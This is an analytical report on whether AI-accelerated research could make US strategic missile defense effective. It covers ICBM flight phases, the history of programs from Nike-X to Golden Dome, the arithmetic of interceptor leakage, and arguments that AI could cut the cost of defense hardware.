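# Whether AI-accelerated research could make strategic missile defense effective

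## How strategic missile defense works and what earlier programs achieved

Strategic missile defense means stopping nuclear warheads delivered by intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which have a range above 5,500 km. The United States has worked on this since the 1950s but has never fielded a defense that could stop a large attack. The question is whether AI-accelerated research could change that. In such research, AI systems do much of the design, analysis, coding and theory behind scientific and engineering projects, so that the projects finish sooner or cost less.

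Whether AI-accelerated research could make strategic missile defense effective depends a good deal on why earlier programs fell short. Some had physics and engineering problems that faster research might help solve. Others lost a vote in Congress or conflicted with a treaty, and it is much less clear that better engineering would have saved them.

### The flight of one missile

A North Korean ICBM fired at Boston would travel about 11,000 km in about 40 minutes, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). The study examines whether the US could stop a small North Korean attack.

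The missile's motors burn for the first three to five minutes of flight, called the boost phase. The missile climbs out of the atmosphere and sheds its empty stages, and by the time the last motor stops it is typically a few hundred kilometers up and moving at about 7 km per second. Its exhaust is so bright in the infrared that satellites 36,000 km away can detect it against the Earth, which is how the US first learns of a launch. The missile is a very good target during this phase because it is a single large object, under heavy stress from its own acceleration, impossible to hide, and still carrying all its warheads. But the defender has only those few minutes to detect the launch, work out roughly where the missile is heading, decide to shoot, and get an interceptor (the rocket that carries the weapon toward its target) to the missile. The interceptor therefore has to start close by, on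 a ship or aircraft near the launch site or in orbit overhead. For a launch from the middle of Russia or China, orbit is almost the only option.

After burnout, a simple missile releases a single warhead. Many Russian, Chinese and American designs can carry several, and a small maneuvering stage called the "bus" releases them one at a time on slightly different courses, so that each falls on its own target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* counts this as a separate post-boost phase. The bus can also release decoys, objects that look like warheads to the defender's sensors. A metal-coated balloon may be enough. Decoys are the best-known countermeasure, a term for anything an attacker does to defeat the defense. They add little weight, which is the main constraint on what a missile can carry.

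Once the engines stop, everything coasts through the midcourse phase, which on an efficient path to Boston peaks at about 1,300 km, more than three times the altitude of the International Space Station. The American Physical Society estimates that this phase lasts 20 to 30 minutes on routes from North Korea to the continental US. The route to Boston is one of the longest, so its midcourse phase lasts about 30 minutes or slightly longer. The bright exhaust is gone by then, but the remaining objects are near room temperature, so an infrared telescope can detect them against the cold of space. Radar can detect them too, although a ground-based radar can't detect anything below its horizon.

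The midcourse phase lasts long enough that a couple of launch sites can cover a whole country, and the defender may get a second shot if the first misses early enough. But there is no air in space to slow light objects, so a balloon weighing about a kilogram follows exactly the same path as a warhead weighing several hundred. Most of the technical dispute over midcourse defense is about discrimination, the task of telling the two apart.

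The terminal phase starts at an altitude of about 100 km, where the air becomes dense enough to affect incoming objects. Balloons slow down sharply and burn up while the heavy warheads keep going, so light decoys stop working. But a warhead descending at 7 km per second, at about 20 degrees to the horizontal, has just under 300 km left to travel. That takes about 40 seconds, and some of that time passes before the air separates the heavy objects from the light ones. An interceptor with so little warning can protect only the area around its launch site. To cover a country this way, the defender needs a battery at every place worth protecting, and the attacker can overwhelm one of them by concentrating warheads on it.

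The weapon on a modern interceptor is a kill vehicle, a homing device with a sensor and small thrusters that steers itself into the target's path and destroys it by collision. It carries no explosive because at a closing speed of 10 km per second, each kilogram already has 50 megajoules of kinetic energy, about what 12 kg of TNT releases. The aim must be very precise, because at that speed the kill vehicle passes a target two meters long in a fifth of a millisecond, and a miss by a few meters does no damage. In their first decades, American designers avoided this difficulty by putting nuclear warheads on the interceptors, which then only had to get close.

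### Nike-X, Sentinel and Safeguard

The US Army's first ICBM defense, Nike Zeus, relied on mechanically turned radars that could each follow only one target at a time. A few warheads or decoys arriving together would have overwhelmed it. The Kennedy administration declined to deploy it, and from 1963 the Army worked on a successor, Nike-X.

Nike-X was a technical advance. Its phased-array radars steered their beams electronically and could follow many objects at once. Its short-range missile, Sprint, accelerated at about 100 g, so it could stay in its silo until the atmosphere had stripped away the light decoys and still reach the warhead in time. Spartan, a longer-range missile with a warhead of about five megatons, later added a layer of defense above the atmosphere.

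None of this was deployed as a defense of the whole country. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, accepted that Nike-X could destroy warheads, but he objected that the Soviet Union could add warheads for less than the US would spend on stopping them, and would certainly do so. Under pressure from Congress and the military chiefs, he nevertheless announced a limited version in September 1967, in a speech that mostly explained why a larger one would be futile. The limited version, called Sentinel, used the same radars and missiles as Nike-X but was meant to stop only the handful of ICBMs that American planners expected China to build.

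Sentinel failed over the location of its missile sites. The Army chose sites near the cities it meant to protect, and people around Boston, Chicago and Seattle learned that nuclear-armed missiles would be based near them. The Nixon administration halted work in early 1969 and in March proposed Safeguard, which would use the same hardware to defend ICBM silos in the thinly populated north. The aim was to preserve an American second strike, meaning nuclear retaliation with the forces that survive an enemy's first strike. Defending silos is easier than defending cities because silos are hard to destroy and saving even a fraction of them is useful. Safeguard got through the Senate that August on a tied vote.

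In 1972 the US and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site. The treaty also banned developing, testing or deploying defenses based in space, in the air, at sea or on mobile launchers, a ban that became important a decade later. The Army abandoned a partly built site in Montana and finished the one in North Dakota, with 30 Spartan and 70 Sprint interceptors. The site became fully operational on October 1, 1975. The House of Representatives voted the next day to close it, and the Army shut it down in February 1976.

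The case for closing Safeguard was largely technical. The Soviet Union had about 1,500 ICBMs and had begun to fit them with multiple warheads, while Safeguard had only the 100 interceptors the treaty allowed. The site also had weaknesses that the treaty did not cause. It depended on two large radars, which an attacker would naturally hit first, and the explosions of its first Spartan interceptors would have partly blinded those radars by creating clouds of ionized air that radar could not penetrate.

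### The Strategic Defense Initiative and Brilliant Pebbles

President Ronald Reagan reopened the question of missile defense in March 1983 with the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which was meant to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete." Peters (2026) describes the plan as a series of layers in *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*, an assessment for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that favors large defenses. Interceptors and directed-energy weapons would attack missiles during the boost, ascent, midcourse and terminal phases, so that each layer left fewer for the next to stop.

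In its early years, SDI spent much of its money on exotic weapons such as orbiting lasers, particle beams, and an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. None came near deployment. Work on a simpler weapon was more successful. In June 1984, an Army test vehicle became the first to destroy a dummy warhead in space by colliding with it, and from then on American programs could abandon nuclear-tipped interceptors and their side effects. By 1987, the plan for a first phase relied on ground-based and orbiting rockets.

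The plan for the orbiting part was to carry interceptors in batches on a few hundred big, expensive satellites, which would obviously make good targets. Brilliant Pebbles, a proposal from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, removed these satellites. Each interceptor would orbit alone, with its own sensor and computer, and could find and chase a missile without detailed instructions from the ground. Thousands of them would be in orbit, each small enough to mass-produce, and no single one would be a valuable target. The SDI office adopted the idea in 1990.

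Brilliant Pebbles is probably the closest precedent in missile defense for what people now hope AI-accelerated research will do. Advances in a neighboring field, small computers and sensors, removed what had looked like a basic flaw in the design. They did not change the number of interceptors that must be in orbit to keep enough within reach of a launch, because that number follows from how fast satellites move, how fast interceptors can fly and how long a missile burns.

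Brilliant Pebbles was canceled before anyone found out whether it would work. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush cut SDI's aim from blunting a full Soviet attack to stopping up to 200 warheads, with about 1,000 pebbles in orbit as one layer of the defense. The Soviet Union dissolved by the end of that year. Congress had already held the program to a strict reading of the ABM Treaty, which ruled out realistic tests of space weapons, and it now cut the funding too. The Clinton administration ended Brilliant Pebbles in 1993 after three inconclusive flight tests. Later boost-phase programs, including a laser on a Boeing 747 and a very fast ground-launched rocket, were also canceled. *Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (2022), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that no American boost-phase system has made it past development.

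### Ground-based Midcourse Defense

The US did field a small midcourse system. The National Missile Defense Act of 1999 committed the country to defend against a "limited" attack, generally understood to mean a few missiles from a country such as North Korea or an accidental launch by a larger power. The ABM Treaty barred such a defense, and the US withdrew from it in 2002. *Defending America* (Trachtenberg, 2025) says the stated purpose of the withdrawal was to allow a limited defense against states such as North Korea.

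Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) has been in service since 2004. Infrared satellites detect a launch, radars on land and at sea track the objects that come off the missile, and a fire-control center calculates where an interceptor could meet them. A booster then carries the kill vehicle above the atmosphere and releases it. The kill vehicle receives updates from the ground as it flies, then uses its own infrared sensor to select one of the objects and steer into it. CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System* lists 44 interceptors, 40 at Fort Greely in Alaska and four at Vandenberg in California, and seven types of sensors spread across 15 time zones.

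Commanders would fire several interceptors at each warhead in case some missed. Outside analysts commonly assume four per warhead. At that rate, the 44 interceptors would be enough for only 11 warheads, and each decoy mistaken for a warhead would use up another four.

The American Physical Society judged GMD and the other current US systems on a deliberately easy test: one North Korean ICBM, or ten in quick succession, with countermeasures North Korea might be able to use but no multiple or maneuvering warheads. It found their capabilities low and expected them to stay low for the next 15 years. According to the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, the Biden administration planned to add 20 interceptors starting in 2028. Lockheed Martin, which is building the successor to GMD's present interceptors, lost 18 months to motor problems and in August 2026 announced that the new model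 had passed two important tests ahead of a design review, according to Novelly (2026), in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*.

### How much of the failure was technical

Peters mostly blames politics for the limited numbers and technology of the US missile defense system. In Peters's account, administrations and Congresses of both parties kept changing their minds about how much they wanted missile defense and how much they would pay for it. The history from 1967 to 1993 gives that view a fair amount of support. Local opposition stopped Sentinel, a treaty limited Safeguard, and a change of president and the end of the Cold War led to the cancellation of Brilliant Pebbles before it had been properly tested.

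Policy explains less of the record since 2002, when the United States left the ABM Treaty. Congress has given missile defense as a whole $10 billion or more a year in recent years, and the American Physical Society puts total spending over more than 65 years at about $400 billion in 2020 dollars, most of it on intercepting ICBMs. Policy can still explain why GMD is small. Trachtenberg points out that leaving the treaty changed American policy very little, and that the Obama administration continued to renounce any defense that would be useful against Russia or China. Congress struck "limited" from the law in 2016, and the country still had 44 interceptors years later. But policy doesn't explain why it is doubtful that even this small system could stop ten missiles from North Korea, which looks like a technical failure, mostly of discrimination.

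Three technical problems have recurred since Nike Zeus: distinguishing a warhead from the decoys and debris around it, reaching a missile before it burns out, and building enough interceptors at an affordable price. AI-accelerated research could conceivably help with all three. It would not directly affect political constraints such as treaties, elections and local opposition to missile bases.

The two kinds of failure overlap more than this implies, though. McNamara fought Nike-X because an attacker could add warheads for less than it would cost to defend against them, and much of the case for the ABM Treaty rested on the same reasoning. Much cheaper and better technology would probably have changed some of the politics too. So a technical breakthrough might matter more than a strict division between the two suggests, if it were large enough to convince legislators and adversaries.

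### Golden Dome in December 2026

Golden Dome is the first program since Brilliant Pebbles to invest heavily in orbiting interceptors. It began with a January 2025 executive order that called for defenses against every kind of missile from every adversary. But General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, who leads the program, has since given priority to defending against attacks by rogue states and surprise strikes on the national leadership.

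Golden Dome's design is still partly a guess. Scoles (2026), in *How Golden Dome's space-based missile interceptors would work*, quotes Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, as saying "There is no architecture," at least in public. The Pentagon says a defined architecture exists but outsiders haven't seen it. The most detailed public picture therefore comes from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of policies for Congress. CBO had to work from the executive order because the Pentagon refused its requests for briefings. The Washington Examiner's *Golden Dome estimated to cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* lists four layers of interceptors in CBO's notional system: one in space, two on the surface that each cover wide areas, and one of regional sites. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the system would include several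 thousand satellites, half a dozen radar and missile sites against ICBMs, and 35 regional sites against cruise and hypersonic missiles (hypersonic missiles maneuver inside the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound). The real program may look quite different. Guetlein says it does, and he gives that as the reason for a price of $185 billion over ten years, compared with CBO's $1.2 trillion over twenty.

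The timetable for Golden Dome has lengthened since May 2025, when President Trump promised to complete it within three years, as SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) recounts. Guetlein now describes two stages, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first, due in 2028, connects existing capabilities. The second, due in 2035, depends on what Guetlein calls next-generation technologies, including directed energy (lasers and similar weapons). Much of the first stage is therefore a better network for older weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Golden Dome Funds Hide in Fiscal 2026 Missile Defense Line Items* (2026) drew a similar conclusion from the 2026 budget documents, which suggested that the Pentagon was using the name as a catch-all for work already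 under way or planned.

The new element, the space-based interceptor, is still being prototyped, with companies competing for prizes. Jamison (2026), in *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*, reported that the Space Force had picked Anduril, Booz Allen Hamilton, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Raytheon and others to develop the interceptors. By August 2026, twelve contractors had passed the first of four milestones, a set of ground tests that varied by company and included moving data from sensors to interceptors and running propulsion systems. For the second milestone, they must show in flight tests, which start in 2027, that they can send an interceptor to a chosen point in space. Each team that succeeds gets $126 million, and the first gets $40 million more. If all twelve succeed, the government will pay out about $1.55 billion of the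 $3.2 billion it has set aside for prizes. Contracts to build a constellation would come only afterward, and only if Guetlein's office considers it feasible.

Other parts are further along, mainly because they resemble things the Pentagon already knows how to buy. In July 2026 the Space Development Agency ordered 36 missile-tracking satellites from two companies for up to $1.75 billion (Dinner, 2026, *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion*). Lt. Gen. Brian Gibson said the program's first large tests dealt with command and control, checking whether the software works and whether data can pass from sensors to weapons along routes that don't exist today (DefenseScoop, 2026, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*). Marcia Holmes, the program's deputy director, said in November that the command system had passed "with flying colors,"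 but the Pentagon has released few details that would let anyone check her claim.

Funding for Golden Dome is in dispute. So far the program has relied on about $24 billion from a law passed in July 2025, including $5.6 billion for space-based interceptors. Republicans passed that law through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested $17.1 billion through reconciliation and only $398 million in the ordinary budget, so most of the money depends on a second reconciliation bill. Senate appropriators were already doubtful of such a bill in June (Novelly, 2026, *'A terrible risk'*). In August, Guetlein warned that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made funding it a priority (Novelly, 2026, *'There is no Golden Dome' unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*). In September, the Senate majority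 leader, John Thune, called the money unlikely.

The House bill includes the $398 million but omits the $17.1 billion, according to a summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The Senate bill, released in mid-November, adds $9.4 billion in regular appropriations for work the administration had wanted to fund through reconciliation, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. Together with the $398 million, that is a little over half of the request. Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, treated this as a cut. It is one, but the committee also declared its support for the program and moved it to funding that Congress can renew every year. In return, the senators want closer scrutiny. They want to abolish the separate Golden Dome fund and to have an independent cost estimate within 90 days of the bill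 becoming law.

Meanwhile, the government was running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap that holds back new funds. In DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026), Holmes claimed not to be worried because the program had already committed all of its earlier money to contracts. Current work can therefore continue, but none of that money is left for new work, which has to wait for new appropriations.

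A former Defense Department official has warned that Golden Dome may not outlast Trump's presidency (Waterman, 2026, *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*). Waterman lists the president's personal branding of the shield, its price and partisan disputes among the dangers. The Pentagon wants a first operational capability by the summer of 2028, about half a year before Trump leaves office. The second stage, which includes the technologies that don't exist yet, needs funding during at least two more presidential terms.

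## Deciding what would count as an effective defense

Golden Dome was originally meant to stop attacks by every adversary. The Arms Control Association reported that its current priority is defense against rogue states and against decapitation, a surprise strike on the leaders who would order retaliation. A system could work well against those attacks and still be nearly useless against a full Russian or Chinese attack.

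A claim that AI-accelerated research would make missile defense "effective" means little without specifying which attack the defense must face and how much leakage (the share of attacking warheads that gets past the defense) is tolerable. People in this debate use at least four standards: stopping a full Russian or Chinese attack, stopping a small attack, protecting missile silos, or defending against whatever an enemy can still fire after the defender has struck first.

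### The arsenals a defense would face

Russia had about 4,400 warheads in its military stockpile in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. Most are in storage or belong to bombers and shorter-range weapons. About 1,596 are on long-range ballistic missiles, 892 of them on ICBMs and 704 on missiles carried by submarines.

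Russia could add to that number by loading stored warheads onto its existing missiles and bombers. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that this could enlarge its deployed arsenal by up to 60%. Loading the submarines would take months, and loading the ICBMs would take several years. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian deployed warheads, expired in February 2026, but Russia says it will keep to the old limits for now.

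China has about 620 warheads. Kristensen and Korda count 409 for ICBMs and 72 for submarine missiles, 481 in all, and China stores most of them separately from the missiles. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) consider that feasible, but note that the projection seems simply to extend the growth rate of 2019 to 2023 and that production has since slowed. American forecasts about China have been badly wrong before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, and in 2020 the Pentagon still put the number in the low 200s.

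North Korea's arsenal is the hardest to count. Kristensen and Korda estimate about 60 assembled warheads, while a South Korean defense researcher quoted in Asia News Network's *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads* (2025) put the figure at 127 to 150. There is no public evidence that North Korea has a working nuclear warhead for an ICBM. For defending the United States, the number of ICBMs matters more than the number of warheads. The DIA counted ten or fewer ICBMs in 2025 and projected 50 by 2035, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea could have 50 long-range missiles by 2035* (2025). A shortage of mobile launchers, which North Korea used to convert from Chinese logging trucks, once limited its ICBM force. The Heritage Foundation (2026) notes that the country can now build its own launchers and warns that more launchers and multiple warheads could in time overwhelm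 existing American defenses.

These figures leave out cruise missiles and hypersonic gliders, which the executive order also covers. With those included, American intelligence agencies expect more than 16,000 missiles to threaten the US by 2035, according to the Washington Examiner's *Missile threat to grow exponentially over the next decade*.

### The arithmetic of leakage

Let p be the kill probability, the chance that one interceptor destroys the target it is fired at. The chance that it misses is 1 − p. If the defender fires k interceptors at a warhead and each miss is independent of the others, all of them miss with probability (1 − p)^k. The defense therefore stops that warhead with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, and it stops all N warheads in an attack with probability

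(1 − (1 − p)^k)^N.

The average number of warheads that get through is N(1 − p)^k.

Pimpale's essay on whether AI could make a disarming first strike possible, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, puts the kill probability of current American interceptors at 55%. With four shots at each warhead, the share of warheads that get through is 0.45^4, or about 4.1%. The table applies that figure to attacks of different sizes, assuming that the defender has enough interceptors and never fires one at a decoy.

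| Attack | Warheads | Interceptors needed | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One warhead | 1 | 4 | 0.04 | 96% |
| Ten single-warhead missiles | 10 | 40 | 0.4 | 66% |
| A limited strike | 100 | 400 | 4 | 1.5% |
| China's long-range missiles | 481 | 1,924 | 20 | practically zero |
| Russia's deployed missiles | 1,596 | 6,384 | 65 | practically zero |

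The interceptors perform equally well in every row, and only the size of the attack changes. A successful test against one target is therefore weak evidence of how well the defense would work in a large war.

The defender can fire more interceptors at each warhead. For a 90% chance of stopping every warhead, it needs three interceptors per warhead against an attack of one, six against ten, and nine against a hundred. Against Russia's 1,596 warheads, it needs about 12 per warhead, or some 19,000 in total. It can use many fewer if it has time to fire one, see whether it hit, and fire again only after a miss. With a limit of four shots per warhead, this method uses fewer than two interceptors per warhead on average and lets through the same share of warheads as firing all four at once.

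Better interceptors help far more than additional ones. If p rose from 55% to 80%, four shots per warhead would let through only 0.16% of warheads, and the chance of stopping all hundred would increase from 1.5% to 85%. This is probably the best arithmetical reason to take claims about AI-accelerated research seriously. Even then, two or three Russian warheads would get through on average, and the defender would still have to build more than 6,000 interceptors.

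### Faults that interceptors share

All of this assumes that each miss is independent of the others. Real interceptors can fail for the same reasons. They are copies of a few designs and depend on the same radars and software, and a decoy that fools one kill vehicle will probably fool the next one of the same type. In 2019 the Pentagon canceled a new kill vehicle because of design problems that it judged insurmountable or too expensive to fix (Sankaran and Fetter 2022, *Defending the United States*). If a flaw like that had stayed hidden until a war, every interceptor with that kill vehicle would have had it.

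If there is a one-in-ten chance of a hidden fault that makes every interceptor miss, and the average kill probability stays at 55%, then interceptors without the fault hit about 61% of the time. The chance of stopping a single warhead with four shots falls from 96% to 88%, and no number of extra shots can raise it above 90%. In an attack with a hundred warheads, the average number that get through rises from four to 12. The chance of stopping all hundred also rises, from 1.5% to about 9%, because the failures now tend to occur together. But there is a one-in-ten chance that all hundred get through.

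A series of tests in which 55% of interceptors hit is consistent with independent misses, but it doesn't rule out a serious fault that appears only under conditions the tests never included.

### How layers combine

If a defense has several layers, their leakage rates multiply. If three layers each stop 80% of the warheads that reach them, then out of a hundred warheads, 20 get past the first layer, four past the second, and on average 0.8 past the third. *'First, we will defend the homeland'* (Soofer, 2025), an Atlantic Council report, makes this a central argument for layered defense, because each layer thins the attack for the next and none has to be perfect. A boost-phase layer is especially valuable because it destroys a missile with all its warheads still on board.

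The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail for different reasons. Sometimes they do, as when balloon decoys defeat a kill vehicle in space but not an interceptor that works inside the atmosphere. However, every layer may depend on the same satellites and command network, and a failure there would weaken all of them at once.

Even with layers, a full Russian attack would be hard to stop. Each of three equally effective layers would have to stop about 91% of the warheads that reached it for an average of one out of 1,596 to land. There would still be a more than 60% chance that at least one landed. In early 2025, when Soofer's report appeared, only the GMD interceptors protected the US against ICBMs. Soofer wanted to add two existing shorter-range interceptors, SM-3 and THAAD, but the Pentagon had not yet integrated them with GMD.

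### Stopping a full Russian or Chinese attack

Reagan set this standard for SDI, and the 2025 executive order returned to it. Cimbala and Lowther explain in *Strategic Missile Defense and Nuclear Arms Control* why it is so demanding. Nuclear weapons are so destructive that the attacker needs to get only a small percentage through, so the defender has to stop practically all of them. A defense with the leakage in the table would destroy 96% of the warheads in a Russian attack, but 65 would still land, each at least several times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

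In January 1967, President Lyndon Johnson met with all the past and current presidential science advisers and Pentagon research directors and reportedly asked whether a national missile defense would work against the Soviet Union. Sankaran and Fetter write that the overwhelming answer was no. Richard Nixon reached the same conclusion about defending cities two years later, when he chose the Safeguard system.

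In 2024, Cimbala and Lowther doubted that either the US or Russia would be able to nullify most of the other's deterrent within a decade. But they also wrote that dramatic breakthroughs in missile defense would not greatly surprise them, so their forecast is weak evidence against a large acceleration of research.

### Stopping a small, accidental or decapitating strike

GMD was built to this standard, and Guetlein's stated priority fits it too. Soofer, who has the most developed version, wants the US to be able to stop accidental launches, North Korean attacks, and limited Russian or Chinese strikes, and would size the defense to about a hundred warheads.

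Soofer worries that Russia or China might try to coerce the US out of a regional war by firing a few nuclear weapons, or threatening to. The attacker would be betting that a president would not start an all-out nuclear exchange in reply. If the US had a fair chance of stopping those few weapons, the attacker would have to give up the idea or fire so many that it invited the massive retaliation it had hoped to avoid. Soofer also argues that allies would have less reason to doubt American promises to defend them, and so less reason to build their own nuclear weapons.

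"Limited" can mean anything from one warhead to a hundred, and over that range the chance of stopping every warhead falls from 96% to 1.5%. Even an unauthorized launch could be large. According to *Russian nuclear forces, 2026*, by Kristensen and colleagues, Russia's newer missile submarines carry 16 missiles each, with an estimated four warheads per missile. One rogue crew could therefore fire 64 warheads, almost six times as many as GMD has interceptors for.

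Soofer accepts some leakage because the aim is to make the attacker doubt that the strike will work. That standard is reasonable for coercion but poorly suited to decapitation. Terminal defenses are practical against decapitation because the defender has only a few places to protect, but an attacker can aim ten warheads at one command post and needs only one to arrive. With the interceptors in the table, at least one would arrive about a third of the time.

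Sankaran and Fetter would narrow the task further. They propose drones armed with interceptors that could reach missiles rising from North Korea but not Russian or Chinese ICBMs. They chose this limit so that neither Russia nor China would have cause to respond.

### Protecting missile silos

A defense of missile silos needs only partial success, which was the reasoning behind Safeguard. Glickman's *Missile Defense of the ICBM Leg* uses the same reasoning to argue for interceptors around the American ICBM fields. An attacker who fails to destroy the silos faces devastating retaliation, so even moderate doubt about success should discourage an attack.

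The defender also has an advantage with silos because it can choose which ones to save. For example, an attacker might send two accurate warheads at each of 400 silos, while the defender has 400 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of destroying the warhead it engages. If the defender assigns one interceptor to each silo, at least one warhead gets through to every silo and all 400 are lost. If it instead picks 100 silos and fires two interceptors at each warhead heading for them, about 64 of those silos survive. The attacker doesn't know which 100 the defender picked, so to be sure of destroying them it must send extra warheads at all 400. Specialists call this preferential defense, and Soofer recommends it for American nuclear forces. Nobody could defend cities this way, because it would mean giving up three quarters of them.

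Glickman thinks the technology is now ready, citing the performance of terminal defenses in Ukraine and Israel and AI-assisted analysis of sensor data, which makes it easier to tell whether an interceptor has hit. The combat evidence is only partly relevant, because the missiles in those wars had shorter ranges than ICBMs and so arrived more slowly than an ICBM warhead would. Still, this standard is the least demanding of the four for an interceptor, and meeting it would take the least further research.

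### Absorbing a weakened second strike

Pimpale's standard for an effective defense assumes a country that attacks first. That country destroys most of its enemy's silos, submarines, mobile launchers and bombers on the ground or in port, so its defense only has to stop the weapons that survive. Pimpale notes that success also depends on how much retaliation the attacker will accept, and that some governments might tolerate the loss of "a city or two."

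Both conditions greatly affect the calculation. Suppose one Russian submarine with 64 warheads survives. With four interceptors fired at each warhead, the chance of stopping every warhead is only 7%, but the chance that no more than two get through is 51%. If the survivor is a Chinese submarine with 12 single-warhead missiles, those chances are 61% and 99%. The Chinese case would take 48 interceptors, just over the number the US has today, if the submarine's missiles carried no decoys and every other Chinese weapon had been destroyed.

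The standard is weakest on that last condition, because Russia keeps its silo missiles ready to launch within minutes. If Russian leaders fired them on warning of the attack, the defense could face hundreds of warheads and would again have to stop something close to a full attack. Pimpale argues that a fast strike could prevent this, since missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a reply. Pimpale also expects AI to make interceptors cheap enough to deploy in the thousands.

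Other governments may apply this standard to an American defense whatever its official purpose. A system that could stop a hundred warheads would be overwhelmed by Russia's whole force, but a cautious Russian planner has to consider that a hundred warheads might be most of what survived an American first strike. Cimbala and Lowther argue more generally that defenses become potential first-strike weapons once they are good enough relative to the offense.

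### The case for an imperfect defense

Only the first standard requires a nearly perfect defense, and many supporters of missile defense don't ask for one. One of their arguments is that an imperfect defense still limits damage. The defense in the table has a 1.5% chance of stopping all hundred warheads, but it stops 96 of them on average. If deterrence fails, perhaps because a North Korean leader expects to lose power anyway, stopping that many would save an enormous number of lives.

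They also argue that a leaky defense complicates the attacker's planning. If there is no defense and the missile is reliable, an attacker who wants a 90% chance of hitting one particular target needs a single warhead. The attacker needs four against a defense that stops only half of what it shoots at, and 55 against the defense in the table. It is therefore plausible, as Cimbala and Lowther argue, that even mediocre defenses can help to deter an attack on American ICBMs.

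The reply, which McNamara made against Nike-X, is that the attacker can send more. His analysts had studied the likely Soviet reaction since 1962 and concluded that the Soviet Union would have to respond or lose its deterrent. It could put more warheads on each missile, add decoys, or build more submarine and mobile missiles. The US would respond in turn, and neither side would be safer. The US armed forces disagreed. They argued that the Soviet Union did not decide the size of its arsenal the way the Pentagon's civilian analysts assumed, and that it could not afford to match every American deployment.

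A larger attack may also leave the defender worse off than having no defense. Suppose an attacker wants ten warheads to land and believes that the defense stops 96%. It will fire about 244, and if the defense actually stops half, 122 will land. Military planners tend to assume that the enemy's weapons work, so such an overestimate is quite likely. The danger is greatest with Russia and China, which have spare warheads or can build more. North Korea, with ten ICBMs or fewer, can't respond on that scale yet.

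Missile defense could also make crises more dangerous. If each side thinks its missiles could get through the other's defense in a full first strike, but not in a retaliation with whatever missiles survived an attack, each has a reason to shoot first. Glickman answers that defenses around silos avoid this problem, because they don't protect the population and so don't make it safer to start a war. That seems right for interceptors with a short enough range, though an opponent would have to be confident that the US could not extend the coverage to cities.

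Soofer disputes that defenses cause arms races. After the US left the ABM Treaty in 2002, the American and Russian deployed arsenals shrank by about two thirds. But the American defense grew to only 44 interceptors, so the reductions are weak evidence of how Russia would respond to thousands. Vladimir Putin has since justified several new Russian weapons as ways to defeat American defenses, and Chinese officials have defended their own build-up in similar terms, according to Sankaran and Fetter. However, governments also say such things about weapons they want for other reasons, and Soofer cites researchers who think politics explains these programs better.

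Russia and China have reacted less ambiguously to Golden Dome. Putin and Xi Jinping called it "deeply destabilizing" in a joint statement, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why the US needs Trump's Golden Dome*. Lieutenant General Adams told the House Armed Services Committee that both countries are probably developing ways to defeat the system in a conflict.

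## What faster research could change

The most detailed case that AI could make missile defense work is *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), by Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Pimpale argues that by the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford defenses that have always cost too much.

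### Pimpale's argument

The argument starts from the claim that the components of a good defense are old. Terminal interceptors and kill vehicles that work in space have existed in some form since SDI, and Pimpale thinks cost and production volume, rather than physics, kept the US from building enough of them. The history only partly supports this. Cost counted heavily against Nike-X, and Brilliant Pebbles was never properly tested. But the doubts about GMD are mostly about whether it can tell warheads from decoys, and more interceptors don't solve that problem.

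The next claim is that aerospace companies spend most of their money on knowledge work. Pimpale looked at the financial filings of Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two American launch companies. Research and development takes 28% to 48% of their spending, and most of that pays for engineering and analysis. Another 21% to 22% goes to finance, legal work, contracts, compliance and business development. The remaining 31% to 51% is the direct cost of what they sell, which includes welders, technicians and purchased parts but also white-collar work such as quality control and test engineering.

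The price of purchased parts also includes a lot of intellectual labor. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to measure its orientation, can cost more than $100,000, although its camera sensor, housing and processor may together cost only a few thousand dollars. Most of the difference pays for research and qualification testing, which the manufacturer has to recover from a small number of sales. Pimpale expects even larger savings on military products, because they need more paperwork and because engineers with security clearances are scarce and expensive. An AI system would need clearance only once, and the government could then run as many copies as it liked.

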